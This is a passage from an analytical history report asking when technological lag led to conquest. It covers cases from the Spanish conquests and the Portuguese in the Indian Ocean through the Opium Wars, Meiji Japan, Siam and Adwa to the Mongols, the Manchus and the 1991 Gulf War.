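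The case that weapons explain the conquest is stronger in Peru. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, killed thousands of his attendants and took him prisoner without losing a man. Most of the attendants carried few weapons or none, so the Spanish owed their victory to surprise as much as to steel weapons. Atahualpa had also just won a civil war, and many of his subjects were glad to see him fall.

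The Inca rising of 1536 is a better test, because by then the Incas knew what they were facing. Fewer than 200 Spaniards and their native allies held the city of Cuzco for months against tens of thousands of besiegers. Horses and steel gave the Spaniards an advantage, but it depended on the terrain. In the mountains, Inca troops destroyed several Spanish relief columns by trapping them in gorges and rolling boulders onto them. When the same troops came down to the coast to attack Lima, Spanish cavalry beat them on flat ground.

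These conquests are evidence that a very large technological lag can be deadly, but not that Europe's own recent wars had given it the decisive weapons. Steel swords and cavalry were many centuries old, and Cortés and Pizarro had few guns. Jacob and Visoni-Alonzo, in *The Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, point out that the Spanish conquered both empires without the technology or tactics historians associate with a European military revolution.

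Spain never conquered the Mapuche of southern Chile, who faced the same swords and horses but had no capital or emperor to capture. They soon learned to ride, and they killed the Spanish governor in 1553. In a rising that began in 1598, they forced Spain to abandon its towns south of the Biobío River.

### The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

Portuguese ships reached India in 1498. The technological gap there was much smaller, because Asians already had gunpowder and guns. De Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, finds that the Portuguese were clearly superior for the first few decades, mainly at sea, and then partly lost their lead.

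Portuguese ships could carry heavy guns and fire them in broadsides. Some Asian merchant ships were built without iron nails and could not withstand this. In 1509 a Portuguese fleet used broadsides to beat a fleet from Mamluk Egypt off Diu, in north-western India. Between 1510 and 1515 the Portuguese governor, Afonso de Albuquerque, took Goa, Melaka and Hormuz, three ports that helped Portugal control trade across the Indian Ocean. He took each by amphibious attack, without a long campaign on land. A similar attack on Aden failed in 1513.

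On land, the Portuguese depended on terrain and allies. In 1504 they held Cochin against the ruler of Calicut, and some chroniclers wrote that a hundred Portuguese had faced 80,000 men. De Jesus puts the attackers at about 5,000 at most, and the defenders at about 130 Portuguese plus Cochin's own small army. Rivers and swamps forced the attackers through narrow openings, where the defenders could concentrate their fire, and an epidemic then killed many of the survivors. European weapons were clearly better in this battle, but De Jesus gives more credit to the defenders' use of the terrain.

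The lead shrank because weapons and the knowledge of how to make them spread. China captured and copied Portuguese guns, and used them when its fleet defeated a Portuguese one in 1522. Asian dockyard workers learned from their employers, and Portuguese mercenaries sold their skills. In 1546 an official complained that smugglers had brought more than 130 cannon with the Portuguese royal arms to kingdoms near Cochin. Two years later Francisco de Lima told the king that "the entire world is full of firearms".

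By 1546 the Sultanate of Gujarat could match Portuguese forces on land. That year its army besieged the fortress at Diu for almost eight months, and the Portuguese captain wrote that "they besieged me like the French". A relief force from Goa broke the siege with a surprise attack and captured 36 bronze guns. The next year 1,800 Portuguese landed near Broach to face about 5,000 Gujaratis, who had cavalry, field guns and elephants. The Gujaratis retreated to draw the Portuguese away from their boats. The Portuguese governor recognized the trap and turned back, and the Gujaratis would not follow him to the river, because both sides knew that the Portuguese were superior only near the water.

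The Portuguese could still use sea power to pressure states they could not invade. They blockaded ports, burned coastal towns and threatened to cut off the horses and sulphur that the Sultanate of Bijapur needed for its wars. They dominated trade routes rather than conquering those states. Ertan and colleagues date India's colonisation to 1765, more than 250 years after Albuquerque took Goa.

### Defeat and deference

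When Europeans tried to go further, they often lost. In 1578 King Sebastian of Portugal invaded Morocco with one of the largest armies his country had ever sent abroad, and died there along with much of it. Omani forces retook Muscat from the Portuguese in 1650 and captured Mombasa, which had European-style fortifications, in 1698. The Dutch lost their colony on Taiwan to the Chinese commander Koxinga in 1662. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, was soon losing, and had to ask for pardon and pay a fine before it could trade again.

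More often Europeans avoided such fights by accepting local rulers' terms. Japan confined Dutch merchants to a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. On the Gold Coast of West Africa, trading companies paid African rulers for the land their forts stood on. Diseases such as malaria also kept Europeans out of the African interior, although smallpox had helped them invade the Americas. In the 2012 regressions, malaria had no significant effect on whether a country became a colony, but it did delay colonisation.

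The dates in Ertan and colleagues' list of countries make the difference between the regions plain:

| Region | Countries colonised | Before 1750 | 1750–1800 | After 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Asia and Africa | 63 | 4 | 6 | 53 |
| Oceania | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The four early cases in Asia and Africa are all islands or island groups: Cape Verde, Mauritius, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. Cape Verde and Mauritius had no inhabitants when Europeans arrived, and the kingdom of Kandy in the interior of Sri Lanka held out until 1815. For 250 years after Portuguese ships reached India, Western Europeans took hardly any large territory in Asia or Africa from the people who lived there.

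### The military revolution debate

Many historians attribute Europe's expansion to a military revolution. As Kinkel (2019) summarizes the argument in a review of *Empires of the Weak*, guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to field larger and better-trained armies, which required larger bureaucracies. Hoffman's tournament model is a related explanation of why European rulers kept improving their weapons. The encyclopedia article *The Military Revolution and European Expansion* states the usual conclusion, that Europeans had a significant military advantage over nearly everyone they met overseas.

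Sharman (2018) disputes this in *Myths of military revolution*. He argues that the features that defined the revolution in Europe, such as rulers' huge armies of drilled infantry, were missing from European expeditions to other continents, where small bands of adventurers and chartered companies did most of the fighting. Mass armies and the states behind them therefore cannot explain these conquests, even if they made Europe strong.

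North Africa is a useful check because the Portuguese and the Habsburgs did commit large armies and a great deal of money there. They gained little for it, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*. Until the eighteenth century, the Ottomans threatened Europe more than Europe threatened Asia. Sharman argues that historians have created a false story of four centuries of Western dominance by combining victories from Cortés to the British success at Plassey in Bengal in 1757 with the conquests of the nineteenth century.

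Sharman (2021) argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans expanded by deferring to strong Asian and African states and finding local allies, while disease made conquest easier in the Americas. They could also dominate the sea without provoking the great land powers, whose rulers cared far more about land and its taxes. On this account, the Portuguese and the Mughals could both expand in the same century because the Portuguese wanted control of the sea and the Mughals wanted land.

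Defenders of the thesis can reply that control of the sea was itself a military advantage and came from technology. Ships that could carry heavy guns across an ocean were among the hardest things to build at the time. The historian Geoffrey Parker, the best-known advocate of the thesis, also treats the artillery fortress as central, because it let a few hundred men hold a port until a fleet came to relieve them. The 1546 siege of Diu fits his argument well. Sharman accepts that Europeans were supreme at sea, so the two sides disagree partly about how much of Europe's success on land still needs explaining.

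European defeats far from home are also weak evidence that the two sides had equally good weapons. Portugal had perhaps 1.5 million people and sent small forces on a voyage of about six months. If 1,800 men could land in Gujarat, face 5,000 and leave in good order, they may well have fought better man for man. Asian rulers' eagerness to buy and copy European guns also suggests that Europeans had better weapons, as does Hoffman's evidence on the arms trade. Sharman can answer that the copying shows how quickly any lead disappeared.

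Some major facts support the thesis. Resenha Crítica's *The First World Empire* notes that scholars have used it to explain why European states controlled about a third of the world's land before industrialisation. But most of that land was in the Americas and Siberia, where the inhabitants were few, had no guns at first, or were dying of new diseases. The land under European control also held a far smaller share of the world's people.

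Sharman's account therefore fits the history of Asia and Africa on land before about 1750 better than the military revolution thesis does. It explains why Europeans stayed near the coast and so often asked for permission. The military revolution thesis better explains how so few Europeans held ports and sea lanes thousands of miles from home. Neither gunpowder nor deference explains much about the conquest of Mexico and Peru, which depended mainly on older weapons, the empires' local enemies and smallpox.

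Sharman's case is harder to defend in India after 1750, even though industrialisation had barely begun. The East India Company won at Plassey with bribery as well as firepower, and Indian bankers lent it money. It then used Bengal's taxes to pay a large army of mostly Indian soldiers. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India, and the British navy controlled the sea. Its opponent Mysore had well-drilled infantry, good cannon and iron-cased rockets with a longer range than any in Europe. The British and their Indian allies still conquered Mysore in 1799. They shipped some of the rockets to England, where William Congreve used them as a starting point for his own.

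## Why did Qing China lose while Japan, Siam and Ethiopia stayed independent?

About forty years later, the British fired Congreve's rockets at China. On 7 January 1841 the crew of the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer belonging to the East India Company, used one to blow up a war junk near Canton (Guangzhou), the only port where the Qing dynasty let Westerners trade. The First Opium War had begun in 1839, after Commissioner Lin Zexu destroyed the opium that British merchants were smuggling in from India. Britain wanted compensation, more open ports and an island.

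### A small force on a long coast

MIT Visualizing Cultures, a history project, puts the British expedition of June 1840 at about 4,000 fighting men and 48 ships, including 16 warships with 540 guns and four armed steamers. Reinforcements later raised the number of men to about 12,000, though an essay for the Hoover Institution puts the total at nearly 20,000. The Qing nominally had 800,000 soldiers, 30 to 40% of them with firearms, but the emperor could mobilise only about 100,000, and getting them into position often took months.

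A British report of 1847 counted 69 British killed and 451 wounded in combat, and estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000. Disease killed far more of the invaders than combat did. Between July and December 1840 alone, 448 men died in British military hospitals.

Most of the British firepower came from wooden sailing ships much like those of Nelson's time. Steam mattered because it helped the British reach their targets. The steamer *Nemesis* needed only six feet of water, so it could enter shallow rivers, and steamers could tow the big warships against wind and tide to within range of the forts. Many of the forts' guns were fixed in masonry, so Chinese gunners could not turn them to follow a moving ship.

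Britain's advantage in weapons depended on conditions such as the weather. In May 1841, thousands of villagers with spears, hoes and a few matchlocks surrounded a company of Britain's Indian soldiers in a rainstorm at Sanyuanli, near Canton. The soldiers' flintlocks would not fire in the wet. One soldier was killed and fifteen were wounded before marines arrived with newer percussion muskets, which worked in the rain.

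The Hoover essay argues that China might have won by letting the British come inland, out of reach of their ships' guns. But the British could do serious damage without going far from the water. In July 1842 about 7,000 of them attacked Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze. The canal carried grain to Beijing, yet fewer than 3,000 soldiers defended the city. The empire had 800,000 troops, but because the British could move by sea and river, they outnumbered the defenders at one of its most important points. The city's fall left the British 45 miles downriver from Nanjing, and the court made peace.

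China also lost time it could have used to prepare. In November 1839 two British frigates beat 29 Chinese vessels, with one British sailor wounded, but Lin's report persuaded the emperor that China had won. Some officials adapted once the fighting became serious. At Wusong in 1842 the British found war junks with paddle wheels that men turned by hand.

The war fits the sequence from lag to defeat well. Britain had better weapons, could bring them within range and had a motive to use them, and no other power protected China. The motive was the least certain of these conditions. The British government won the House of Commons vote over the war by 271 to 262, so five members could have reversed the result by changing sides, even with the same technological gap.

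### The price of defeat

The Treaty of Nanjing (full text in the USC US-China Institute's *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842*) gave Britain Hong Kong "in perpetuity" and opened five ports to British merchants. China agreed to pay 21 million dollars by the end of 1845: 12 million for the cost of the war, 6 million for the opium and 3 million for Chinese merchants' debts. It also agreed to stop requiring the British to trade only with licensed merchants. Later treaties took away China's right to set its own tariffs and let foreigners be tried by their own consuls instead of Chinese courts.

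In 1856 Britain, soon joined by France, went to war with the Qing again. The Qing could still win a battle when the enemy attacked a well-prepared position. In June 1859 their gunners at the Dagu forts, which guarded the river route to Beijing, drove off a British squadron and caused more than 400 casualties. The allies returned the next year with a much larger army, took the forts from the landward side and occupied Beijing.

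China's largest loss of land was to Russia, which barely had to fight for it. China ceded about 600,000 square kilometres north of the Amur River in 1858 to avoid fighting Russia as well as Britain and France, according to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018). That was about 4% of the empire's 14 million square kilometres. After further losses to Russia and Japan, the Qing still ruled roughly nine-tenths of that territory when the dynasty fell in 1912.

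Foreign powers dominated Qing China rather than conquering it. None annexed the whole country, and its emperors kept their throne, raised armies and conducted their own diplomacy. Domination gave foreign merchants most of what they wanted without the cost of governing some 400 million people. The powers also restrained one another. When Japan took the Liaodong peninsula in 1895, Russia, France and Germany made it give the land back.

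### When and why China fell behind

In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade argues that Chinese and European armies were roughly equal from about 1550 to 1700, and that China fell far behind only between the mid-eighteenth century and the Opium War. In the earlier period, Chinese commanders copied foreign cannon and drilled musketeers to fire in volleys. In the 1680s Qing armies besieged the Russian fort of Albazin on the Amur, and Russia agreed to abandon it. Europeans were already better at building warships and artillery fortresses, but Andrade does not think this made them superior overall.

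He attributes the later gap to how often each side fought. China fought constantly during the fall of the Ming dynasty and the Qing conquest, and its armies kept improving. After the Qing destroyed the Zunghars, their last great rivals on the steppe, in the 1750s, they faced few serious threats for eighty years. Europeans meanwhile fought the Seven Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars. They also made gunnery more scientific. In the 1740s the English mathematician Benjamin Robins measured the speed of musket balls by firing them into a pendulum, and showed that air slowed them far more than gunners had assumed. His work helped designers make lighter guns that could fire the same weight of shot.

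Hoffman blames China's military lag partly on its nomadic enemies, but Andrade thinks China learned as fast as Europe until it began to fight fewer wars. If Andrade is right, the lag in 1839 was less than a century old and did not have deep roots in Chinese culture.

The obvious objection is that the Qing were often at war during this peace. Between 1760 and 1810 they fought in Burma, Vietnam and Nepal, and spent eight years suppressing the White Lotus rebellion at home. Andrade can reply that none of these enemies threatened the dynasty as its seventeenth-century rivals had. That seems right, but it means the kind of enemy mattered as well as the number of wars, which brings his argument closer to Hoffman's. Japan had been at peace even longer and was just as unready when American warships arrived in 1853.

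Others put more weight on tax revenue. Sng and Moriguchi argue in *Asia's Little Divergence* that rulers of larger countries find it harder to monitor their officials, who can then extort money from taxpayers. These rulers have to keep taxes low and government small so that people have enough left to live on. Before 1850, taxes and spending on public goods were considerably higher in Japan than in China. The Qing might therefore have struggled to pay for a modern navy even if they had wanted one in 1800.

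Internal revolt cannot explain the defeat of 1842, because the great rebellions came later. The Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864), which killed at least twenty million people, helps explain the defeat of 1860, when the court was also fighting for survival in the south. It also weakened Beijing's hold on the provinces, because governors raised their own armies and taxes to defeat the rebels.

Court politics made it harder to learn from any of this. After Lin, the emperor sent an official named Qishan, who saw that he could not hold Canton and offered Britain Hong Kong and six million dollars. The emperor confiscated Qishan's property and sentenced him to death, though he later commuted the sentence to exile. Officials who saw this had good reason to send false reports. The Qing rulers were also Manchus governing a far larger Chinese population, and they hesitated to give Chinese commanders the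 best weapons.

The long peace best explains the gap that existed in 1839. Low taxes, rebellion and fear of the emperor better explain why China attempted so little reform in the eighteen years between the Treaty of Nanjing and the fall of Beijing.

### Self-Strengthening

After 1860, provincial leaders such as Li Hongzhang began the Self-Strengthening Movement. They built arsenals, shipyards and ironworks, opened language schools and naval academies, and sent students abroad. Feng Guifen, whose ideas guided the movement, wrote in 1861 that the only thing China had to learn from the barbarians was "strong ships and effective guns."

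American Affairs' *Technological Progress in Chinese Political Culture* describes some of the results. By 1890 China had the eighth-largest navy in the world. But the state's industrial ventures suffered from heavy official supervision and corruption. One arsenal took years to produce its first Remington rifles, and two years later they still cost more than imported ones. China also built railways more slowly than Japan. Its first line, 14.5 kilometres long, opened near Shanghai in 1876, but officials had it torn up the next year amid local unrest. By 1894 Japan had more than 3,000 kilometres of track, while China had only a few hundred.

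Critics at the time faulted the idea that China could import machines without changing anything else. Wang Tao, a writer who had lived in Britain, warned that "superficial imitation" would fail without the institutions behind Western technology. American Affairs makes the same argument and says that, in hindsight, the reforms were doomed.

But the new weapons did help the Qing defeat rebels and, in the 1870s, reconquer Xinjiang, a vast territory in Central Asia. These enemies were less organised than the Qing, who did much worse against France. In August 1884 a French squadron destroyed China's southern fleet at Fuzhou in under an hour, while Li's northern fleet stayed out of the battle.

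### The ships China had in 1894

China and Japan went to war over Korea in 1894. The war is the best example of the difference between owning technology and using it, because China had the stronger navy on paper. Its combined fleets were about twice the size of Japan's, and Li's northern fleet alone was roughly equal to the whole Japanese navy. It had two German-built ironclads, each with four 12-inch guns and heavier armour than any Japanese ship.

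The fleets met off the Yalu River on 17 September. China lost five ships and Japan none. Japanese shells repeatedly hit China's two ironclads without piercing their main armour, but the ironclads ran short of ammunition. The Japanese cruisers were faster, kept better formation and carried dozens of quick-firing guns, which could fire several times as fast as most guns on the Chinese ships.

Japan therefore also had a technological advantage, although a recent one. Quick-firing guns had spread through the world's navies in the late 1880s and early 1890s. The northern fleet had received its last large foreign-built ships by 1888, and in 1891 the finance ministry suspended purchases of foreign ships and guns for two years. The fleet had been close to the frontier in 1888 but was behind it by 1894 because China had no reliable system for keeping it up to date.

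China also lost because its forces were poorly organised. Elman notes that the northern fleet fought almost alone. It retreated to its base at Weihaiwei, where Japanese troops landed along the coast, captured the forts from behind and turned the forts' guns on the ships. When the surviving ships surrendered in February 1895, a Chinese officer asked Japan to return one of them on the grounds that it belonged to the Guangdong fleet, which had taken no part in the war. On land, Chinese units carried many different kinds of rifle, so they could not easily share ammunition. Japan had a general staff, a conscript army and standard weapons.

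In the peace treaty, China gave up Taiwan and agreed to pay 200 million taels of silver, more than twice its government's annual revenue. The defeat was a greater shock than any earlier one. Many officials could dismiss the Europeans as barbarians with good guns, but Japan had faced the same threat from them and started its reforms later than China.

### What Japan reformed, and in what order

Japan had some warning from China's defeat. MIT Visualizing Cultures' *The Opium War in Japanese Eyes* (2010) uses illustrated Japanese books about the war that date from 1849, four years before Commodore Matthew Perry's American squadron arrived. The shogun's government gave way to Perry and soon signed treaties much like China's. Their low fixed tariffs and foreign courts put Japan under foreign domination too.

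Japan was also politically divided. Koyama and colleagues point out that the shogun directly ruled only about 15% of the country. Some 260 lords governed the rest, with their own armies, laws and taxes. Two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Choshu, fought Western navies themselves. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and a British, French, Dutch and American fleet destroyed Choshu's shore batteries the next year. Both domains then bought Western weapons, and in 1868 they led the coalition that overthrew the shogun in the name of the Meiji emperor.

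Japan's new leaders centralized political power first. In 1871 they abolished the domains, which put the whole country under a single government. They introduced public schooling in 1872, and conscription and a national land tax in 1873. The land tax gave the government a steady income in cash, and conscription meant it no longer had to rely on the samurai, the hereditary warriors, whose stipends it ended in 1876. The government did not face its most dangerous revolt, by samurai from Satsuma, until 1877, and by then it had a conscript army that could defeat them.

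| Reform | Japan | Qing China |
|---|---|---|
| First lasting railway | 1872 | 1881 |
| National system of modern schools | 1872 | 1904 |
| Central bank | 1882 | 1905 |
| First national assembly | 1890 | 1910 (advisory only) |

Many Japanese opposed these reforms. In 1873 and 1874 peasants rose against the land tax, the schools and conscription. Some believed that the government was draining people's blood and sending it down the new telegraph wires for foreigners to drink. Japan's will to develop does not explain its success, according to a review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence*, a book on the Japanese state, because men like Li Hongzhang wanted to develop China too. The difference was that Japan's reformers controlled a national government that could raise money for the reforms and put down resistance to them.

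Even Japan was slow to escape foreign domination. Foreigners kept their own courts there until 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs only in 1911, more than fifty years after the first treaties.

### Why the same threat had opposite effects

Japan became more centralised under Western pressure, while China became less so. Koyama and colleagues attribute this to the two countries' sizes and to where the threats came from. China had traditionally faced one major threat, from the northern steppe, and kept its capital and much of its administration in the north. After 1842 it had to defend a long southern coast against navies and an inland border against Russia. In 1874 its leading statesmen openly disagreed about which frontier to prioritise.

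Their model treats a country as a line of length *χ* with an enemy at each end. A government builds military strength *M* at one base, and that strength falls by *β* for every unit of distance from it. In a simplified version, the government must match an enemy of strength *Λ* at both borders. If the two enemies are equally strong, the best place for a single base is the middle, and it needs a strength of:

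*M* = *Λ* + *βχ*/2

Two regional governments could each put a base on their own border, and each base would need a strength of only *M* = *Λ*. A base costs *m*₀ + *θM*², where *m*₀ is the fixed cost of setting it up and *θ* determines how fast the cost rises with strength. A single government pays the fixed cost only once, but in a long country it has to be far stronger at the centre to be strong enough at the edges.

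Here is an example with invented numbers, in which *Λ* = 10, *β* = 1, *m*₀ = 50, *θ* = 1 and each unit of length yields 60 in tax:

| | Small country (length 4) | Large country (length 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Total tax revenue | 240 | 1,200 |
| Cost of defence from one centre | 194 | 450 |
| Cost of defence from two centres | 300 | 300 |

The small country survives only if it unites, because two regional governments would each collect 120 but need 150. The large country can afford either arrangement, but two regional governments cost less than one central one. Strong threats on two sides therefore push a small state to pool its resources and a large one to hand power to its regions. Koyama and colleagues add that reform brings in more resources, which a small state badly needs. A large state's main problem is coordination, so it has less reason to risk reform.

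The history fits in several respects. The Qing court let governors keep their own armies and a new tax on goods in transit, and the governors built the best arsenals and shipyards. But the court feared them and refused to let them create new administrative structures without its approval, so China got neither a strong centre nor strong regions. The court's fear proved reasonable, because the provincial assemblies it introduced as part of its Japanese-style reforms after 1901 helped bring it down in 1911 by declaring independence.

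One difficulty for the theory is that China was as large after its 1895 defeat as before, yet that defeat convinced many of its leaders that the whole system had to change. Ma and Rubin (2023) offer an explanation based on ideas in *Ideology and Economic Change*, an unfinished draft. They argue that centralised states are slower to abandon an official ideology because the rulers who give the orders prefer things as they are. In Japan, separate domains could respond to defeat on their own. China's rulers could explain away earlier losses, but not a loss to Japan, which had by then shown which Western practices an East Asian country could usefully copy.

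The two theories can be combined. Japan's divided government may have let Satsuma and Choshu change their minds early, and the country's small size then made unification worthwhile. But both theories were designed largely to explain the same two countries, so their fit with those countries is weak evidence for either. South-east Asia is a harder test for the argument from size. Vietnam and Siam were both fairly small and faced European navies, but France conquered Vietnam while Siam stayed independent.

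### Siam between two empires

Siam, now Thailand, had almost no industry, and its army could not have stopped Britain or France. Its kings avoided war with them by making concessions early. In 1855 King Mongkut signed a treaty with Britain that limited import duties to 3% and put British residents under their own consul. Burma's kings, by contrast, fought Britain three times, and by 1886 Britain had annexed the whole country.

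Siam's position became more dangerous as France advanced from the east. In July 1893 two French gunboats forced their way past the forts at the river mouth and anchored at Bangkok. King Chulalongkorn hoped for British help, but Britain advised him to accept France's terms. He gave up his claims to the land east of the Mekong and paid three million francs.

The rest of Siam stayed independent because neither Britain nor France wanted the other as a neighbour there. In January 1896, they agreed that neither would send troops into Siam's central river basin without the other's consent. Fazal thinks rivals over a buffer state can rarely make such a promise credible, but each kept this one because it wanted the other to keep it too.

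Chulalongkorn used the time to centralise his government. He replaced local ruling families with salaried officials, built railways and hired advisers from several countries so that he did not depend on any one of them. His government also gave the provinces of western Cambodia to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In return, each power gave up some of its legal privileges in Siam.

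By a common estimate, Siam lost almost half the territory it had claimed, which brings it close to this report's threshold for conquest. That estimate probably overstates the loss. Thongchai Winichakul's *Siam Mapped* (1994) showed that the kingdom had no fixed borders before this period, and that many of the small states on its edges had paid tribute to more than one overlord. Siam kept its core territory, its dynasty and its own foreign policy. Burma and Vietnam lagged about as far behind Europe and were conquered, so location and diplomacy have to explain Siam's survival.

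### Rifles at Adwa

Ethiopia stayed independent by winning a battle. In 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy, which held the coast to his north. The Amharic text allowed him to use Italy as an intermediary with other powers, but the Italian text required him to, which would have made Ethiopia a protectorate. He rejected the treaty in 1893, and Italy went to war.

Menelik had spent years buying weapons with money from ivory, gold, coffee and slaves. Most came through the French port of Djibouti, some came from Russia, and Italy had supplied thousands of rifles when it thought he was a client ruler. By early 1896 he had about 100,000 men, most with breech-loading rifles, and about 40 cannon. The Italian general, Oreste Baratieri, had fewer than 18,000 men, including several thousand Eritreans. Unusually for a colonial battle, the African side had rifles comparable to the European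 side's.

The Italians still lost partly through their own mistakes. Both armies were running out of food, and Menelik would soon have had to withdraw. But the Italian prime minister, Francesco Crispi, had sent Baratieri a telegram mocking his caution, and Baratieri's generals wanted to attack. On the night of 29 February, Baratieri sent his brigades through the mountains near Adwa with a poor map. One brigade marched to the wrong hill, miles ahead of the others. In the morning the Ethiopians surrounded it, then defeated the other brigades in turn.

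About 6,000 men on the Italian side died, roughly a third of the force. Crispi resigned, and that October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence, though it kept Eritrea. The victory is a clear counterexample to the strong form of the claim that falling behind in technology leads to conquest. Ethiopia had almost no factories, no railway and few schools, yet it defeated an industrialising European state. Menelik had closed the gap in firearms, the technology that mattered most, and his larger army and Baratieri's errors also helped him win. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and conquered the country within a year.

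### Modern arms without a modern society

Non-Western countries have generally adopted new weapons much faster than other new technologies, and Ethiopia was an extreme case. A government can buy rifles abroad without first having the industry to make them. The political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender describe this pattern in *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, a Journal of Politics blog post summarising a dataset on the adoption of arms technology across all countries since 1850. In every region except Western Europe, most countries have been closer to the frontier in weapons than in economic development.

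A large economic lag did not always lead to conquest, partly because the gap in weapons was often smaller than the gap in income or factory output. Those economic measures can therefore make a country look more defenceless than it was. But Qing China's defeat at the Yalu showed that modern weapons were not enough against an enemy who organised them better.

The weapons also changed politics at home. Hariri and Wingender argue that in Western Europe, arms improved alongside towns, industry and education, so the groups that could resist a ruler grew stronger as his army did. Elsewhere, rulers often got modern guns while those groups were still weak. They call this a "coercive imbalance" and find that it led to less democracy, more repression and more corrupt bureaucracies.

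A simple correlation would not prove this, since repressive rulers might buy more guns. Hariri and Wingender therefore use when new weapons appeared and how they spread geographically to isolate adoption that did not depend on a country's own politics. The method works only if nothing else that affects politics spread in the same way at the same time. That is a demanding assumption, because trade, foreign advisers and colonial pressure also spread between neighbouring countries.

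Menelik's reign fits their argument. He used his imported rifles both to fight Italy and to conquer the peoples to his south. In 1894, two years before Adwa, his army overran the kingdom of Wolayta and killed or enslaved thousands of its people. But modern arms did not always protect a ruler. In October 1911, soldiers of the Qing dynasty's own new army began the mutiny that ended the dynasty's rule.

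## When has the less advanced side won, and is conquest still the penalty?

The Manchus who founded the Qing dynasty had themselves conquered a more advanced society when they took China from the Ming in the seventeenth century. The Mongols had done the same to the Song in the thirteenth. Neither conqueror could match China in industry, printing or shipbuilding when the fighting began.

### How the Mongols beat the Song

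In 1200 Song China was probably the most technologically advanced society in the world. Its people printed books, used paper money, steered by compass and built warships with paddle wheels. Its armies threw gunpowder bombs and later carried fire lances, tubes that shot flames and later developed into guns. The Mongols were herders who relied on mounted archers, and at first they had little experience of taking walled cities.

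The Mongols acquired that skill from the people they conquered. In 1234, after more than twenty years of war, they destroyed the Jin dynasty of northern China and gained its infantry, siege engineers and gunpowder makers. Their war against the Song began the next year and lasted until 1279. Rivers, rice fields and fortified cities made cavalry much less useful in the south.

The decisive siege was at Xiangyang, a fortress on the Han River that blocked the way to the Yangtze. Liu Zheng, a general who had defected from the Song, urged Kublai Khan to attack there and helped him build a river fleet to cut off supplies. About 100,000 men surrounded the city in 1268, but the walls held. In 1271 Kublai asked his kinsman Abaqa, who ruled Persia, for engineers. Two of them, Ismail and Al al-Din, built counterweight trebuchets, which hurled stones using a falling weight instead of the teams of men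 pulling ropes that Chinese machines relied on. One of Ismail's trebuchets threw stones of about 90 kilograms.

In early 1273 the Mongols broke into Fancheng, across the river from Xiangyang, and massacred its defenders. Xiangyang's commander then surrendered, changed sides and helped persuade other garrisons along the Yangtze to give up.

Technology helped the Song hold out for 44 years, while the Khwarazmian Empire in Central Asia and Persia had fallen to the Mongols in about two. But the Mongols could draw on skills from much of Asia, and by 1273 they had better siege engines than the Song. The Song court also drove away capable commanders, including Liu, who had defected because he feared his rivals there.

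### How the Manchus beat the Ming

The Ming lead over the Manchus was clearest in artillery, but the Manchus closed most of that gap between 1626 and 1633. In 1626, Ming gunners at Ningyuan drove off Nurhaci, the founder of the Manchu state, using European-style cannon that the Ming had obtained with Portuguese help. His son Hong Taiji set out to get the same guns, and his Chinese craftsmen cast their first ones in 1631. In 1633 the Ming officers Kong Youde and Geng Zhongming, who had led a mutiny, sailed over to him with cannon and thousands of soldiers, including some gunners trained by Portuguese instructors.

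Even so, a Chinese rebel, Li Zicheng, brought down the Ming government. Bad harvests, epidemics and heavy taxes had set off revolts across northern China, and the government could not pay many of its troops. In April 1644 Li took Beijing, and the emperor hanged himself. Wu Sangui, the Ming general who guarded the pass into Manchu territory, let the Manchus through to fight Li. They took Beijing for themselves, then spent almost forty years subduing the rest of the country, largely with Chinese soldiers.

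These two conquests refute the claim that the more advanced society always wins. They fit better with the narrower claim that the side with more advanced weapons wins. Both conquerors had acquired first-rate siege weapons before their decisive victories, and both had excellent cavalry when cavalry was still among the best fighting forces anywhere. But if weapons are what matter, a general lead in technology gives little protection, because a rival can hire or capture the few specialists it needs.

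Industrialisation made it harder to catch up this way. A few captured gunfounders could cast cannon in a frontier town, but building a ship like the *Nemesis* took ironworks, engine shops and coal mines.

### Did technology win the Gulf War?

In August 1990 Iraq invaded and annexed Kuwait. An American-led coalition bombed Iraq's forces for almost six weeks in early 1991, then drove them out with a ground attack that lasted about 100 hours. The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops to the enemy, fewer than one in 3,000. Biddle (1996) calculates in *Victory Misunderstood* that this was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Most published forecasts of coalition losses had been more than ten times too high. The war has since become a common analogy for what a lead in a new technology, including AI, might do.

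Many American officials concluded that technology had won the Gulf War. *The Long Shadow of the Gulf War* (Lissner, 2016) quotes the Pentagon's final report, which described a "military-technological revolution in warfare". Stealth aircraft had disabled Iraq's air defences, and precision-guided weapons had hit more than ten times as many targets per flight as unguided bombs. Bombing destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks in the theatre before the ground attack began, and conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers.

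Biddle's main objection is that too many Iraqis survived the bombing and fought. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks were left, and the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, had lost less than 24% of its tanks. The crews of at least 600 tanks in the units blocking the coalition's advance fought back. By comparison, the German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944.

On 26 February, in a sandstorm, an American cavalry regiment ran into a Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. One troop of 9 tanks and 12 Bradley armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, and Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle. At Medina Ridge an American brigade made a frontal attack on a Guard brigade of about the same size and destroyed it with no American casualties.

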